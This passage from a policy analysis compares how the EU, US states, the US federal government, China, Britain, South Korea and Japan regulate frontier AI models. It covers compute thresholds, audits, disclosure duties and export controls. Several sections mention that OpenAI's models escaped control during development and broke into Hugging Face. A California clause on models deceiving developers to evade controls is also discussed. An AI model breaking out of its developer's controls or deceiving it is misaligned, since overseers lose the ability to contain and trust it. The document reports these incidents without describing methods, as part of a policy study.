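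The ban departs from the Act's usual reliance on intended purpose. It applies regardless of training compute or whether a model is among the most advanced, which addresses Hacker and colleagues' complaint that fairly ordinary image models can do serious harm. It covers systems, not the capabilities of the underlying model, so a developer may still build a model that could generate such images. Elsewhere, the same amendment reinforces the reliance on intended purpose by clarifying that a part of a product counts as a safety component only if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce safety risks.

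### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act. It was the first chatbot to receive such a designation, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT averaged 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, more than three times the law's threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

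OpenAI will then have to assess and reduce the service's systemic risks. "Systemic risk" is broader here than in the AI Act. It can include harm to elections, children or fundamental rights, whether or not the harm comes from advanced capabilities. The law will also require independent audits of ChatGPT, so the product will face compulsory outside review before the model does.

This second route depends on how many people use a service, so it would miss a very capable model with few users. It also covers only ChatGPT, not the many products other companies build on the same models. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose study Uuk summarises, points out that the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build or train models. She concludes that neither law can replace the other.

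Böswald thinks the main remaining gap is between two teams at the Commission, one that enforces the platform law and another, the AI Office, that enforces the AI Act. She wants them to connect their risk assessments and develop a shared way of classifying risks. If an audit found that ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice, for example, the platform team could demand changes to the service, such as age checks or warnings. If the cause lay in how OpenAI had trained the model, the AI Office would be better placed to follow it up, provided the platform team passed on the finding.

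## How other governments have drawn the line

Outside the EU, most governments still let developers judge their own models, and those that intervene seldom use a law written specifically for AI models. The United States has changed its policy most often. It introduced a reporting requirement in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. By the summer of 2026, it was deciding case by case who could use the most capable models.

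### A duty to report, and its repeal

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer had to tell the government about the training run, how it protected the model's weights, and what its red-team tests had found. But the developer ran those tests itself and did not need permission to release the model.

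The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The developer of the protein model ESM3 would therefore probably have had to report its largest version, but not the small version that anyone can download.

Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule. The US therefore dropped the reporting requirement before it could learn much about whether it worked.

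### California rejects audits and adopts disclosure

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

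The auditor would have checked whether the company was complying with the law, including its own protocol, not whether the model was dangerous. If a violation caused serious harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for later violations. For a $100 million training run, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

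Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public false confidence. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The objection about size is a reason to cover more models, while the objection about settings is a reason to regulate uses instead, as France, Germany and Italy had wanted. Both are valid criticisms of a compute threshold, but neither is an argument against audits, which would be just as useful under a better test of which models to cover.

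Exactly a year later Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

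The law doesn't require an audit. A company has to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, and it can truthfully answer that it used none. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but to enforce the ban, state officials would have to find out that a statement was false or misleading. METR could challenge Anthropic's August report largely because it had read the private version.

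California's definition of a critical incident has a gap much like the EU's. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. It might apply to the break-in if the models deceived OpenAI rather than just getting past its barriers.

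New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. The duties start in January 2027.

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks. Any such consensus covers only disclosure, since both state laws leave testing and the decision to release a model to the company.

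### Federal pressure without a federal law

The US federal government's attitude changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. In late May the White House invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order, then abruptly postponed the signing. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

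The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
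3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that important infrastructure can improve its defences first.

The trigger is a capability test rather than training compute, but it covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

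*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the procedure by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The White House had still not published the document on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it is much harder to see why the public can't know what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

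The government was already going well beyond voluntary tests. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's foreign staff, so the company switched off both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a national security review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

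That same month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026).

An export control is a clumsy way to review a model because it restricts who may have a product without setting a standard the product has to meet. Another developer could therefore learn little from Anthropic's case about how to avoid the same treatment. But the control let the US take a leading model off the market within days of Fable 5's launch. The EU also has the power to take a model off the market but has not publicly tried to use it.

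In September the administration went back to relying on companies' promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Trump, who opposes federal legislation, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. METR, an outside evaluator, was doing this difficult work at Anthropic that same month.

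The companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company also has until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to put minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place. The companies will apparently write those standards themselves, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. This is still more than they offered in 2023, when they promised the White House outside red-teaming but no audits. They meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation replaced them, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and no federal regulation has replaced them.

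### Three proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal proposals grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft. It would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought it was the best federal safety framework yet proposed but harmful overall, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

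On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's rules on advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. The bill's duties, which included independent audits, increased with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

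Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the checking:

- The **FRONTIER Act** relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
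- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses such organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

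Supporters of verification organisations hope for a competitive market. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes the idea, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes can keep up with the technology in a way that fixed rules can't. But developers may choose the verifier most likely to approve their models. Competition would improve the checks only if the government regularly tested the verifiers' work and removed lenient verifiers.

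The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by having the government run the tests, but the government would then have to find testers. It is also the only proposal that would deal directly with a model that escapes during development, as OpenAI's did in July. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and Mythos Preview was only eight months old when the draft appeared. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders almost at once.

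None of the three was law in December 2026, and Congress has been slow even with narrower bills. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Consumer law and lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without an AI law. If a developer advertises a safeguard it does not have, that may be deception regardless of the model's size. The agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

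This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but only after a company has broken them. The FTC can't require a test before release. For a first offence, it can usually only order a company to change its practices, with fines if the company breaks the order.

Private lawsuits could go further. Duball, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, under a state law against computer intrusion. If the claimants win, developers could be liable for what a model does during a test, even if the model is not on sale. Such liability is uncertain in the EU because the AI Act exempts activity before release.

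### China checks what a chatbot says

China requires official review before launch, but the review mainly concerns what the model says. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public and exempt models that a company uses only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes ordinary chatbots, the provider has to assess its security and file the result with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials also test the model with their own questions. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. Apps built on a model that has already passed need only a simpler local registration.

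The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination, commercial secrets and personal privacy. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

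A model could meet all these targets and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. A government framework from September 2025 does discuss weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance. China has shown that a state can review hundreds of models before launch if it has a definite standard. Its standard is much easier to apply than one for dangerous capabilities would be, because an official can recognise a forbidden answer by reading it.

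### Britain, South Korea and Japan

The British government has skilled AI testers, but no law requires companies to let them test a model. Its AI Security Institute examines models by agreement with developers, who decide whether to act on the findings. The Labour Party promised binding rules in 2024 for the few companies that build the most powerful models, yet the institute still depends on their cooperation. Relying on cooperation probably helps the institute get early access, since companies have less to fear from a tester that can't punish them, but a developer with something to hide can refuse to be tested.

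South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year. Under Japan's AI law of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate serious problems and give advice. The law has no compute threshold and no fines.

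### The rules side by side

| Measure | Trigger | Duty | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, top tier | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Developer; the Commission can test | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall |
| US: 2023 order (revoked) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for biological models | Report training, security and test results | Developer | None in the order itself |
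| US: 2026 order | Classified hacking test | None; early access is voluntary | Government, if the developer agrees | None |
| US: 2026 joint commitment | Signing it | Internal controls and an audit | Auditor hired by the company | None |
| US: FTC | Unfair or deceptive practice | Keep safety claims truthful | FTC, afterwards | Orders, then fines for breaking them |
| California: SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown, reasonable care | Developer and annual auditor | 10–30% of training compute cost |
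| California: 2025 law | 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Developer | Up to $1 million |
| New York: 2025 law | Much the same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Developer, with a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US: FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Advanced models; duties vary with developer size | Disclosure, risk management, audits | Independent verifiers | Government can block a model |
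| US: MONITOR Act (proposed) | Advanced models | Get approval before release | Independent verifiers | Government can block a model |
| US: SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators | Government can block a model; liability |
| China: 2023 measures | Public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing before launch | Provider, then the regulator | Warnings, suspension, fines under other laws |
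| UK: AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | None | Government testers | None |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, report to the ministry | Developer, with the ministry behind it | Up to 30 million won |
| Japan: 2025 law | None | Cooperate with government policy | Government can investigate | None |

Every compute threshold outside the EU is ten times the EU's, except the one for biological models. Two of Mistral's models therefore probably fall in the EU's top tier but below the thresholds in California and South Korea. The three governments that wanted to protect European developers had a fair complaint on this point, though California's law did not exist when they made it.

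### What changed governments' minds

Governments have moved towards verification since 2023, but not steadily. The US required reports in 2023, and California's legislature voted for audits in 2024. Newsom then vetoed the audit bill and Trump repealed the reporting requirement, within four months of each other. California and New York later passed laws that require disclosure but not audits. In 2026 the federal government became much more willing to inspect models, although it still relied on agreements, requests and export controls.

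This last change began as a response to models' capabilities rather than to incidents. Mythos came out in April, the executive order followed in June, and OpenAI's models did not break into Hugging Face until July. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) links the August testing procedure to the break-ins that companies had just disclosed, but Trump had set the deadline for that procedure two months earlier. The incidents probably mattered more for the September commitments. Duball says the Hugging Face attack started the latest push for safety, and by then developers themselves were calling for slower progress.

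Neither explanation fits every government. China began its reviews in 2023 because it wanted to control what information the public gets from chatbots. EU legislators had set the August 2026 start date for the EU's enforcement powers two years earlier, so those powers would have taken effect regardless of that summer's events.

The American approach could also disappear quickly, because so little of it is in legislation. Trump ended Biden's reporting duty by signing an order, and a later president could drop the tests and the customer approvals in the same way. The companies could abandon the September commitments without breaking any federal AI law, although the FTC might ask whether they had misled their customers.
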